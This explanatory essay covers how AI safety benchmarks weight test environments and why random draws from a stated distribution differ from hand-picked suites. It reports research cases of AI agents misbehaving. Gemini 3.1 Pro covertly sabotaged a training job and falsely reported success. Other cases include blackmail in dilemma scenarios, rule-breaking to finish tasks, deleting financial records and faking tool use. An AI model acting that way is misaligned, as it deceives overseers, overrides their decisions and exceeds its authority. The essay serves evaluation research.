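# Testing AI safety on randomly drawn environments instead of a hand-picked suite

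## What a safety benchmark score is an average of

A safety benchmark consists of a set of test situations and a rule for deciding whether an AI system behaved unsafely in each one. Researchers run a system through the situations and report a percentage, usually the share of attempts that went wrong. In most benchmarks, the designers chose the situations themselves, a few dozen or a few hundred of them, and the score is an average over those situations. Another procedure, which some statisticians use to test their own methods on artificial data, is to write down a probability distribution over situations, draw thousands from it at random, and report the average with its sampling error. That score estimates the average over the whole distribution. A reader has to know which kind of average a score is before drawing conclusions about the system.

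Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) followed the first procedure in *Unfinished-Bench*. They built 97 scenarios in seven simulated organisations, including a retailer, a regional health system and a university. In each scenario, an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) receives an ordinary work assignment that it can complete only by breaking a workplace rule. For example, the payment it is told to send still lacks a second signature, or the mailboxes it is told to delete are under a legal hold. The agent can stop and report back, or break the rule and finish. Code then checks whether the protected item changed. When the rule appeared in an internal document and the test software repeatedly pressed the agent to finish, violation rates across twelve models ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

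A safety benchmark score is an average over the scenarios tested, though it is easy to read as a fact about the model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tests 72 models on 270 scenarios, thirty in each of nine categories of harmful instruction, and reports a mean violation rate of 54.4%. It concludes that most of the models would comply with harmful instructions in more than half "of the scenarios tested". Without that phrase, which a headline would leave out, the sentence becomes a claim about how the models behave in general.

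### Environments, runs and violation rates

An *environment*, written e, is everything the tested system encounters in one test: the task, the instructions, the tools, any simulated people, and the rules for how these respond. A *run* is one attempt by the system in one environment. The *safety property* is the condition every run should satisfy, for instance that the system changes only records it is authorized to change. A *judge*, which may be a few lines of code or another language model, decides whether a run violated the property.

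Language models generate their outputs partly at random, so the same system in the same environment may satisfy a safety property in one run and violate it in the next. The *violation rate* r(e) is the probability that the system violates the property in a run of environment e.

That probability belongs to a whole configuration. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) lists what must stay fixed for it to be clear what a score describes: the underlying model, the software around it, its tools, its prompts, the rule for when it stops, and its budget. Lee and colleagues raised the average violation rate for rules in documents from 32.2% to 43.6% without changing the models, by instructing them to see the task through and sending them back to work when they stopped early.

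Now let P be an *environment distribution*: a statement of how probable each environment is. Bayesian statisticians would call it a prior. The *average violation rate* under P is

θ_P = E_{e~P}[r(e)]

The average violation rate is the sum of the violation rates in each environment, each multiplied by the probability of meeting that environment. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use the same structure for success rates. Chance first selects a task, and then the course the agent takes on that task. In their small example, the agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on a task that comes up with probability 0.75, and with probability 0.8 on a task that comes up with probability 0.25. Its average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the two task probabilities were swapped, the same agent would score 0.65.

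### The weights inside a hand-picked suite

The formula also applies to an ordinary benchmark, even though the benchmark's description mentions no distribution. If a suite has n environments and each counts once, its score estimates the average of their n violation rates. This average is θ_P for the distribution that puts probability 1/n on each chosen environment and zero on everything else. Milletarì and Kundu call this distribution the empirical task distribution.

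An invented example shows how much a safety score can depend on which environments it averages over. An office agent must not alter records it isn't authorised to touch. It meets three kinds of environment: ordinary ones, blocked ones, where something stands in the way of the task, and blocked ones with a deadline. Two systems, X and Y, have the violation rates below. The fourth column describes a suite of twenty environments, ten blocked and ten blocked with a deadline, whose designers chose them because they expected trouble there. The last column is the *usage mix*, an environment distribution meant to match the agent's real work.

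| Kind of environment | Violation rate of X | Violation rate of Y | Weight in the suite | Weight in the usage mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 90% |
| Blocked | 2% | 1% | 50% | 9% |
| Blocked with a deadline | 30% | 5% | 50% | 1% |

On the suite, X scores (2% + 30%) / 2 = 16% and Y scores (1% + 5%) / 2 = 3%. Under the usage mix the figure for X is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 0.57%. An office that hands X ten thousand tasks and trusts the suite's percentage will expect 1,600 violations, and on average it will get 57. Both numbers are correct, and X is the same system in both. The suite's figure is the answer for someone who wants to know how X behaves when half of its obstacles come with a deadline and nothing ever goes smoothly. (The weights can also change which of the two systems looks safer.)

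Real suites get their weights in similar ways. Lee and colleagues gave each of seven risk categories 14 scenarios, except for one with 13, which is a sensible way to cover the risks. But the retailer got 20 of the 97 scenarios and the health system got 8, so an agent's conduct at the retailer counts two and a half times as much in the overall rate. In every scenario with a rule, the goal conflicts with the rule, because Lee and colleagues wanted to know what agents do in that situation. Their percentages are therefore rates *given a conflict*, and don't measure how often an agent at work would run into one.

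The average also depends on how the cases are weighted. Under pressure to finish, the twelve models broke rules in 43.6% of runs when the rules appeared in documents, and in 8.5% of runs when the user had stated the same rules in the assignment. Lee and colleagues report the two rates separately. An equal weighting would give an average of about 26%. In a workplace where users state nine in ten rules, the average would be 12%.

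Sometimes the weighting is deliberate. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how often models take a misaligned action under pressure, gives each domain equal weight. This keeps a domain with many scenarios from dominating the average, but the equal weights don't reflect how often each domain comes up. More often, the mix depends on what material was available. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 12.3% of the articles took their test items only from readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% did so in part. Random sampling was the only method in 7.0%. Even random sampling from an existing pool reproduces that pool's mix.

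Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, measured how unevenly 25 popular benchmarks of ability weight different levels of difficulty. They estimated each question's difficulty from the success rates of many models, scaled the difficulties from 0 to 1, and calculated how far the questions would have to move, on average, to be spread evenly along that scale. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks the distance was at least a tenth of the scale, so some levels of difficulty count for much more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Sun and colleagues defend an even spread only as a default for people with no prior information about which difficulties matter.

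Milletarì and Kundu point out that repeated attempts at the same suite can make the benchmark's own mean as precise as one likes but "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix". A thousand runs of X in each of the twenty environments would give 16% with a very small error, but the rate in the office would still be 0.57%.

Rates from actual use are weighted the opposite way. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 took one kind of unwanted action, aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That rate is an average over whatever work the company monitored, most of which may have given the model no occasion to misbehave. Anyone who compares it with a rate from a suite made up entirely of conflicts is comparing two distributions of situations as much as two models.

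### How statisticians test their own methods

Statisticians have long faced a version of this problem. They often test a method of analysis with a *simulation study*, which *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) describes as a computer experiment on data created by pseudo-random sampling. The researcher fixes a true value, generates artificial data in which that value holds, applies the method, and compares its estimate with the true value. Repeating this many times shows how far off the method is on average and how often its confidence intervals contain the true value. Real data rarely permit this, because the true value is unknown. The process that produces the artificial data is called the *data-generating mechanism*.

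In a small example, Morris and colleagues simulated data to test three standard models (exponential, Weibull and Cox) that estimate a hazard ratio, the factor by which the rate of some event, such as death, differs between two groups. They generated the data in two ways, one with an underlying rate that stays constant over time, as the exponential model assumes, and one with a rate that rises. Across 1,600 repetitions, all three models were close to unbiased when the rate was constant. When it rose, the exponential model was off by about 10% of the true value, while the other two stayed close to unbiased. A study that used only the constant rate would have missed the exponential model's bias.

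Morris and colleagues propose planning such studies with a scheme called ADEMP, named after its five parts: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. Most of it also applies to safety testing.

| Part of the plan | Hazard-ratio study | Test of the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Learn what a wrong assumption about the event rate does to the estimate | Learn how often the agent alters records without authority |
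| Data-generating mechanisms | Constant rate, rising rate | Environments, with a distribution over them |
| Estimands | The true hazard ratio | No exact counterpart; the nearest is the list of records the agent may change |
| Methods | Exponential, Weibull and Cox models | Systems X and Y |
| Performance measures | Bias, coverage of confidence intervals | Violation rate |

In a simulation study, the estimand (third row) is the quantity that the *tested method* tries to estimate, but an office agent does not estimate anything. Writers on benchmarks use the word for the quantity that the *score* estimates, which here is θ_P. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* uses this sense to distinguish success on the observed mix of tasks from success on a stated target population. The same runs can be used to estimate either, but a ranking for one may not hold for the other.

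A simulation study can only estimate performance, because the researcher generates a finite number of datasets. Morris and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report a *Monte Carlo standard error* with every result. In a benchmark with randomly drawn environments, this standard error measures the uncertainty from drawing a finite number of environments and runs.

Statisticians, too, mostly pick their test cases by hand. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*, and most used fewer than 20 data-generating mechanisms. Of the 97 studies that generated data from a parametric model (a formula with numbers to fill in), 69 took none of those numbers from real data. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, found much the same in 100 psychology articles. The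 median study had 16 conditions, and in 83% of the studies the researchers set the parameters themselves. About 58% tried every combination of their chosen values, 37% tried some of the combinations or varied one factor at a time, and 5% used a handful of separate scenarios. This breakdown has no separate category for mechanisms drawn at random.

The choice of mechanism matters there as well. *Exploring Consequences of Simulation Design for Apparent Performance of Statistical Methods* (2020) compared five ways of generating data for meta-analysis, which pools results from separate studies, and found that they often led to different conclusions about the same methods. In *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025) make a distinction that safety testers could use. A mechanism is realistic if it resembles something in the world, but a set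 of mechanisms is practically relevant only if their proportions roughly match those in the situations the results should apply to. Studies usually leave unclear which situations those are. Similarly, a suite of office tasks can consist entirely of realistic scenarios and still give half the weight to scenarios with a deadline, when only one in a hundred real tasks has one.

A minority of statisticians randomly draw the mechanisms that generate their simulated data. By the time of *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2012), researchers who simulate dose-finding trials had several competing ways of doing this. In *All models are wrong, but which are useful?*, Rudolph, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested whether flexible machine-learning estimators of a treatment's effect beat conventional ones in general. They argued that a few chosen settings tend to favour somebody's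 preferred method, so they drew 3,000 mechanisms from a stated distribution. In the most complex group, with 1,000 observations per dataset, the two conventional estimators had a bias of more than ten percentage points in 11.1% and 13.3% of the mechanisms, and the flexible ones in none. Ge and Díaz (2026), in *Orthogonal machine learning for conditional odds and risk ratios*, have since applied the approach to other measures of treatment effect, using hundreds of random mechanisms.

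A study of only two mechanisms can't produce a result like "in 11.1% of mechanisms". That percentage also applies only to the kind of mechanisms tested. Rudolph and colleagues used mechanisms with a yes-or-no treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and six background variables, and they acknowledge that their conclusions could differ in more complex settings.

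## What random draws can show that a chosen suite cannot, and the reverse

Suppose a tester draws 299 environments independently from a stated distribution, runs the system once in each, and sees no violations. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the average violation rate over the whole distribution, including environments that weren't drawn, is below 1%. If experts had picked the 299 environments, the same result would not support such a claim about environments they didn't pick. Random drawing has other advantages, most of which also come from knowing how the environments were selected. But a hand-picked environment can expose, in a few runs, some failures that a random sample of practical size would probably miss.

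### From the drawn environments to the rest

When chance picks the environment and the system then gets one run in it, the test ends in a violation with probability θ_P, the average violation rate. The probability that n independent tests all come out clean is therefore (1 − θ_P)^n. If θ_P were ε or higher, that probability would be at most (1 − ε)^n. To keep it at or below δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

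draws. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) this means 299 draws for a bound of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

The confidence level describes the test procedure. A system whose true average is 1% or more would pass the 299-draw test at most one time in twenty. System X from the office example, whose rate is 0.57% under the usage mix, would pass that test about 18% of the time and the 2,995-draw test almost never. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that even a very small failure rate can produce many failures when people use a system millions of times. A system that passes the stricter test could still have an average just under 0.1%, which would mean almost a thousand violations in a million tasks.

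The same arithmetic works for a hand-picked suite, but it bounds only the average over that suite. Twenty chosen environments with fifteen clean runs each give 300 clean runs, enough to put the average over those twenty below 1%. To say anything about a twenty-first environment, the tester has to argue that it resembles the twenty. The tester may have good reasons to think so, but they have to come from something other than these runs.

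The drawn environments also have to be new to the system. In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents by trial and error on randomly arranged 5 × 5 grids, each with one goal cell and one lava cell. An agent had fifty steps, and earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for reaching the lava. Running out of steps counted as an acceptable failure, and stepping into the lava as a catastrophe. They varied the number of training grids from one to 1,000, trained the agents for a million episodes, and then tested them, without further learning, on other grids from the same distribution. They repeated the experiment with nine random seeds.

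The standard agent performed almost optimally on 1,000 training grids but still walked into the lava on some new ones, which contained the same dangers and differed only in layout. The exact rates appear only in a chart. For the harder version of the task, where the agent at first sees only part of the map, the chart's scale for catastrophes is marked from 0 to 9%. Combining nine separately trained networks, or adding a classifier that blocked moves it recognised as dangerous, made catastrophes rarer but did not eliminate them.

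Those training grids were also a random sample. But because the agents had learned on them, an absence of failures there could not bound the failure rate on the rest of the distribution. The difference appeared only when the agents were tested on newly drawn grids.

### Drawing whole worlds

In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, OpenAI safety researcher Kalai (2025) proposed applying this kind of guarantee to training methods instead of finished models. The tester examines the alignment process, which is the code that people write to produce a trained and, they hope, aligned model. The tester draws many simulated worlds, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated actors, and runs the process in every world to produce a separate model there. Each simulation then continues, and a small program checks whether it meets the tester's criterion for failure,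 such as an AI taking control or somebody using it to kill everyone. Simulation lets the tester include outcomes that would be too dangerous to test in reality.

If a process has at least a probability ε of failing in a randomly drawn world, a large enough sample of worlds will very probably include a failure. A process that never fails in the sample will therefore very probably not fail in another world drawn from the same distribution. Kalai left out the details of the theorem and said that no paper on the proposal existed yet. One version follows from the zero-failure bound, by which 299 worlds without a failure put the failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Every world requires its own training run, so this test would take 299 runs. Kalai called the proposal "kind of an expensive process" and said that its efficiency needs work.

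Kalai cautions that the real world is not itself drawn from the generator. The distribution has to be one "from which the real world is a plausible sample", and researchers have to design it with the real world already in mind. He still prefers a broad range of worlds to a single careful simulation, because a simulation that is wrong provides no guarantee, while testing across a broad range may still reveal the problem.

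The guarantee is weak, though, if a world like ours is a plausible draw but an unlikely one. Suppose worlds like ours make up 0.5% of the distribution, and a process fails in all of them and nowhere else. Its average failure rate is then 0.5%, so it would pass the 299-world test 22% of the time and still fail in our world. To rule this out, the tester would need a far larger sample or a distribution that gives worlds like ours far more weight.

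Kalai said the idea was loosely based on a 2021 paper from his time at Microsoft Research, which he did not name. The closest match among his 2021 publications in the *BibTeX records* of dblp, a computer science bibliography, is *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at a conference in 2021. It concerns programs that learn from several datasets, each from a single domain, and then have to perform well in new domains. For example, a program might learn to read road signs from photographs taken in Florida, Wyoming and Alabama, then have to read signs from another state. The domains are drawn from a distribution, just as environments are drawn from an environment distribution.

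Garg and colleagues note that generalising to arbitrary domains is impossible, since no algorithm can recognise a yield sign if it has never seen one or anything like it. Their simplest proof of generalisation to new domains from the same distribution uses only the first example from each dataset. Those examples are independent draws from the overall distribution, so the standard guarantees of learning theory apply. Similarly, the zero-failure bound uses one run in each drawn environment so that the runs are independent.

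### An error bar for a stated population

An error bar describes how far a result might move if someone repeated the procedure, so its meaning depends on what would vary in the repetition. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested each model with 20 runs of a fixed scenario. According to the paper, its 95% intervals show how much the measured rate could change with another 20 runs. For a model that misbehaved in 19 of the 20, the interval is about 76% to 99%, and it applies only to that scenario. If a tester instead draws 2,000 environments from the usage mix and gives system X one run in each, the expected estimate is 0.57%, with a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.17 percentage points. This standard error applies to the rate across the whole usage mix.

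Randomly drawn environments can give a very narrow error bar even when the population they come from is of little interest. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes "Monte Carlo stress tests", which simulate a system's decisions in many randomly drawn worlds. The tester uses the results to estimate the probability that the system breaks a constraint and its average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. An institution sets a limit on each, and only decision rules within both limits may be used.

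The proposal's measurements come from a simulation of two fixed rules, not from tests of an AI model. One rule always acts aggressively and the other always acts conservatively, over 20 steps. The world starts out normal and at each step has a 2% chance of turning adverse for good. In normal conditions the aggressive rule earns 1.2 per step and the conservative rule 1.0. In adverse conditions both lose 2 per step, and the aggressive rule loses another 10 when the change happens. A total of −40 or lower counts as a violation. Over 200,000 runs for each rule, the average totals were nearly equal, at 8.75 for the aggressive rule and 8.87 for the conservative one, but the violation rates were 7.8% and 2.0%.

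The example shows that two decision rules with almost the same average payoff can differ greatly in how often things go badly wrong. The violation rates follow from Duffey's choice of a 2% chance at each step that the world turns adverse. The aggressive rule ends at −40 or lower exactly when this happens within the first four steps, a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.76%. The conservative rule does so only when it happens at the first step, a probability of 2%. If Duffey had chosen 4%, the rates would have been 15.1% and 4%. Duffey states that all results are conditional on the declared scenario generator, and that testers should report how they calibrated it and how sensitive the results are to it. The paper also describes stress tests of human intervention and of a system facing shutdown, but gives no numbers for them.

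### How failures spread, and what drives them

An average violation rate of 1% could mean that every environment carries a 1% risk, or that one environment in a hundred is certain to go wrong. By running the system twice in each drawn environment, a tester can tell the two apart. The probability that both runs violate the safety property is the mean of r(e)², and so the variance of the violation rate across environments is

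Var[r(e)] = P(both runs violate) − θ_P²

Systems X and Y in the office example have almost the same average violation rate under the usage mix, 0.57% and 0.59%. Assume that all environments of one kind share the rate given for that kind. If a system has broken the property once in some environment, the probability that a second run there will break it again is 16% for X and 1% for Y. X's violations come disproportionately from a few environments, so an office might keep X away from urgent jobs that have hit an obstacle. About three quarters of Y's violations happen in ordinary work, where no such rule would help. Rates also vary across the environments of a chosen suite, but how much they vary depends on which environments the designers included.

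A further step is to find out what the troublesome environments have in common, by regressing violations on the features that the generator drew. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this for the UK AI Security Institute. They built 11 environments in which an AI has an opportunity to do something its users would not want. In one, an assistant selects the messages that a chief executive should see, and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. Within each environment they varied 12 features, such as whether the AI has a stated goal, whether something threatens it, whether its instructions encourage it to act independently, and the date. They drew the value of every feature at random and independently of the others, collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models, and fitted a logistic regression:

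odds of a violation = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, b is a baseline, and each c is the estimated effect of one feature. Under this equation, a feature multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the other features are. Doubling the odds turns a rate of 1% into about 2%, and a rate of 33% into 50%.

The listed values allow up to 7.4 million combinations in each environment, and there were only about 2,400 samples per model and environment, so testing every combination was impossible. It was also unnecessary, because with independent random draws each sample gives information about all twelve effects. In hand-written scenarios, a threat, a goal and a promise of privacy may always appear together, and then no analysis can separate their effects.

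The largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, putting its goals in conflict with those of humans, explicitly warning it against acting in ways humans would not approve of, and giving it instructions about independence. Järviniemi and colleagues had picked six of the features, such as a threat of replacement, because they should matter to an AI that acts strategically. Those six explained about as much of the behaviour as the other six. More capable models tended to react more strongly to goal conflicts, though individual models differed widely. These results are narrower than the sample size suggests, because people wrote the 11 environments and only the features varied at random. The equation also has no term for features that matter only in combination, such as a threat that changes behaviour only when nobody is watching.

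### Tuning to a known test

Once a suite is known, developers can train a system to do well on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such training in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their evaluation places a model in an ethical dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger dataset to about 1%. But training against the evaluation did not reduce misalignment on separate, held-out automated audits. The researchers got the same improvement on the evaluation with one twenty-eighth of the data by training on chats in which a *user* faces a dilemma and asks for advice,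 and the model trained on those chats also did better on a broader assessment.

Fresh random draws would have been only a partial defence here, because the researchers trained on tens of thousands of new scenarios that Claude had generated with a structure similar to the test scenarios. A developer who has a sampled benchmark's generator, or can imitate it, can do the same. Random draws prevent a system from passing because it has already seen the test items, as the agents in the lava grids had seen their training grids, but they can't prevent a developer from fitting the system to the distribution. Such improvements may not generalize far. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that extra training on documents meant to shape a model's alignment changed its behaviour in tests close to the training material, but left it indistinguishable from the baseline in tests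 where it acted as an agent.

The people who write a test can also tune it. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no violations in their first versions, and they had to rework the environments until some appeared. They describe how this can mislead a researcher who adjusts a scenario containing a threat to the AI until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The researcher should expect some drop whatever they remove, because they kept the version that happened to produce the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore judged their revisions on randomly drawn combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

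### What one chosen environment can prove

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a system never does something, even if it occurs in a very unlikely situation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases its stress tests on this logic. Testers take the argument that a system is safe, identify a property it relies on, and look for any situation where that property fails. They can make the circumstances as unfavourable as they like. Such tests are better at showing that a system has vulnerabilities than at guaranteeing that it has none, because there may always be an attack that nobody tried.

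The main scenario of Lynch and colleagues is a good example of a situation that experts can design on purpose. An AI agent is the chief research assistant on a fictional project at an AI company. The team is about to run a training procedure that removes a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent's earlier objections are on file, the project lead has declared the matter decided and restricted the agent's right to post, and the job will start at 22:00. The agent has access to the training pipeline, which loads a stored file without verifying its contents.

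In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues present, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team. Instead, it planted a file of zeros so that the job ran normally but removed nothing, and then reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked pointed questions. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models and had another model classify the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once. The other ten models never intervened covertly in 200 runs, although most of them often intervened openly (Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs).

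A random sample would probably have missed this, because the scenario combines an objection on record, a final decision against it, a restricted channel and an unchecked file. Suppose a generator of office and laboratory tasks produced such a combination once in 100,000 draws. A sample of 2,995 environments would then have a 97% chance of containing no example. Even if the model committed covert sabotage in 11 out of 20 such cases, a tester would need about 545,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Methods for finding rare failures can reduce that number, for instance by drawing more often from situations that someone already suspects.

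Lynch and colleagues found this scenario by deliberate search, revising it against a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn against using its rates to rank the models, since a low rate may only mean that nobody has found the version in which that model would misbehave. Even within the scenario, 20 runs without a failure only rule out rates above 14%, by the zero-failure bound. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It sabotaged the work covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too few runs to tell whether the suspicion made a difference.

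With so few scenarios, people can read what happened, and all 240 transcripts are open to inspection. In another scenario from the same work, GPT-5.5 helps a founder close down a company. In one run, it sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and deleted the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder, but it refused to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had agreed. All of this would count as one violation in a violation rate over thousands of draws.

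A fixed scenario is also easy to repeat on each new model. Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why*, which covers the same research as Kutasov and colleagues, reports that earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in the company's evaluation, and that no model from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward has done so. Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like that evaluation, so its perfect score is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

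Even if a model behaves safely in every chosen scenario, the suite may have left out the one in which it would misbehave. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants at a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They caution that a model inclined to sabotage might do so only when highly confident of not being caught, or might wait for some other trigger. Random draws will also miss this behavior if the generator never produces the trigger.

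### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

Duffey recommends separating the search for failures from the estimation of failure rates. Testers may search as aggressively as they like, but they should compute any rate they report under a declared distribution, so that nobody mistakes "failures were found" for "failures are likely". Chosen environments suit testing whether a system can fail in a particular way, and whether it still does after a repair. Testers need random draws to estimate how often the system fails across a stated range of situations, and how unevenly those failures are spread.

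In the office example, running X once in each of the suite's ten environments with an obstacle and a deadline has a 97% chance of revealing at least one violation. Ten draws from the usage mix have a 6% chance. The suite is therefore the better choice for finding out whether X has a weakness, but it doesn't measure how much that weakness matters in the office. Under the usage mix, blocked tasks with a deadline account for 1% of the work and slightly more than half of X's violations. Testers who find a failure by searching can add that kind of environment to their distribution, but they then have to justify the probability they give it.

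## Deciding which environments count and building a generator

To draw environments at random, a tester first has to specify which environments are possible and how probable each one is. The usage mix for the office agent (90% ordinary tasks, 9% blocked, 1% blocked with a deadline) is only a start. The tester also has to decide what blocks the task, who could remove the obstacle, which records the agent can reach and how the simulated colleagues answer. Any of these choices can affect the violation rate, and the generator will build in probabilities for them even if the tester doesn't choose them deliberately.

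### From a claim to a list of probabilities

The first step is to state the claim that the score has to support. For the office, it might be "Over the next three months, system X will alter records without authority in fewer than 1% of the tasks that our staff give it." This defines the population of environments as tasks from these staff, in these months, with the tools the agent will have then. If the claim were just "X is safe for office work", nobody could tell whether the generator should include a hospital's patient records.

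The next step is to list the features that differ between environments. Sauer and colleagues advise researchers planning a simulation study to sort its components by how they will set them, which also works here. The tester fixes some components because the claim specifies them, such as that the agent works with records. The tester fixes others for convenience, such as the company's name, and should say so, because they could make a difference after all. Everything else varies and needs a range of values with a probability for each.

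For the office agent, the list might look like this. The numbers are invented, but they add up to the usage mix.

| Feature | Values | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | None, or something blocks the task | 90%, 10% |
| Deadline | Yes or no | Yes for 10% of blocked tasks and 1% of the others |
| Supervisor | Reachable or away | Away for 30% of blocked tasks and 5% of the others |
| Records within reach | Payroll, customers or stock | 10%, 60%, 30%, whatever the other features |

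The tester also has to state which features depend on one another. Here the deadline and the supervisor both depend on the obstacle, so the generator draws the obstacle first. The probability of an environment with obstacle o, deadline d, supervisor s and records k is

P(o, d, s, k) = P(o) × P(d | o) × P(s | o) × P(k)

where P(d | o) is the probability of d among tasks with obstacle o.

Leaving out a dependence can change the result considerably. Under these numbers, 1.9% of all tasks have a deadline. A generator that drew obstacles and deadlines independently would still produce the correct overall shares of blocked tasks and of tasks with deadlines, but only 0.19% of its tasks would have both, instead of 1%. X's average violation rate would then come out at 0.34% instead of 0.57%.

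A list like this suits a generator that fills in templates. If the generator instead draws random programs, or has a language model write each environment, it is harder to say how probable any particular feature is.

Some draws will be broken or impossible: the deadline has passed before the assignment arrives, or the file that the agent needs doesn't exist. The tester has to discard these, and discarding them changes the distribution. If kind k has weight w_k and a share v_k of its draws survives the check, its new weight is

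w_k v_k / Σ_j w_j v_j

where the sum runs over all kinds. Suppose every ordinary draw survives, along with 90% of the blocked draws and half of those with an obstacle and a deadline. The tester has then thrown away only 1.4% of all draws, but X's average violation rate has fallen from 0.57% to 0.41%, because complicated environments break more often and X misbehaves in complicated environments.

A tester can keep the weights at 90, 9 and 1 by replacing each broken draw with another of the same kind. This doesn't help if, within a kind, the environments that pass the check are easier than those that fail. The tester should therefore record how many draws of each kind failed, and why.

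### Records of real use

If people already use an earlier version of a system, the tester can sample their requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI do this. They draw user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, delete everything after each message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A judge model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The tester doesn't have to assign probabilities to requests, because a kind of request that makes up 1% of the traffic will make up about 1% of the sample.

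The researchers can check these forecast rates by running the same judge on real conversations after release. They compared the method with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models misbehaved on them. In 13 cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. The replays also looked realistic to another model, which classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the runs in each conventional benchmark they tried. OpenAI has since started using the method alongside targeted tests in its safety review before release.

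The forecasts were less impressive when compared with simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the replays did better than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and their average score across categories was no better.

A sample drawn from usage records represents only the use that those records cover. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, company accounts, traffic from other firms' software, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They state that their estimates best represent the filtered traffic. An employer whose staff mostly work with attached files would learn little from these estimates.

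Records also preserve the conversation better than the rest of the environment. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the mix of conversations was the same, any difference from its real rates had to come from the replay set-up. Most of the largest errors came from the set-up, and with a perfect one the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

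The difficulty grows when an agent uses tools, because the records contain only the tools' responses to the old model's actions, and the new model may act differently. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools. They then showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose wrong 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model gained access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

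Old records can mislead even when they are plentiful. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting misbehaviour rates were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates in OpenAI's traffic, which is useful to outsiders who can't see that traffic. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few people were using agents in 2023.

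Like any random sample of practical size, a sample of records will probably miss very rare failures. A new model can also change what people ask for, so that last month's traffic no longer represents next month's.

### Expert judgement and even coverage

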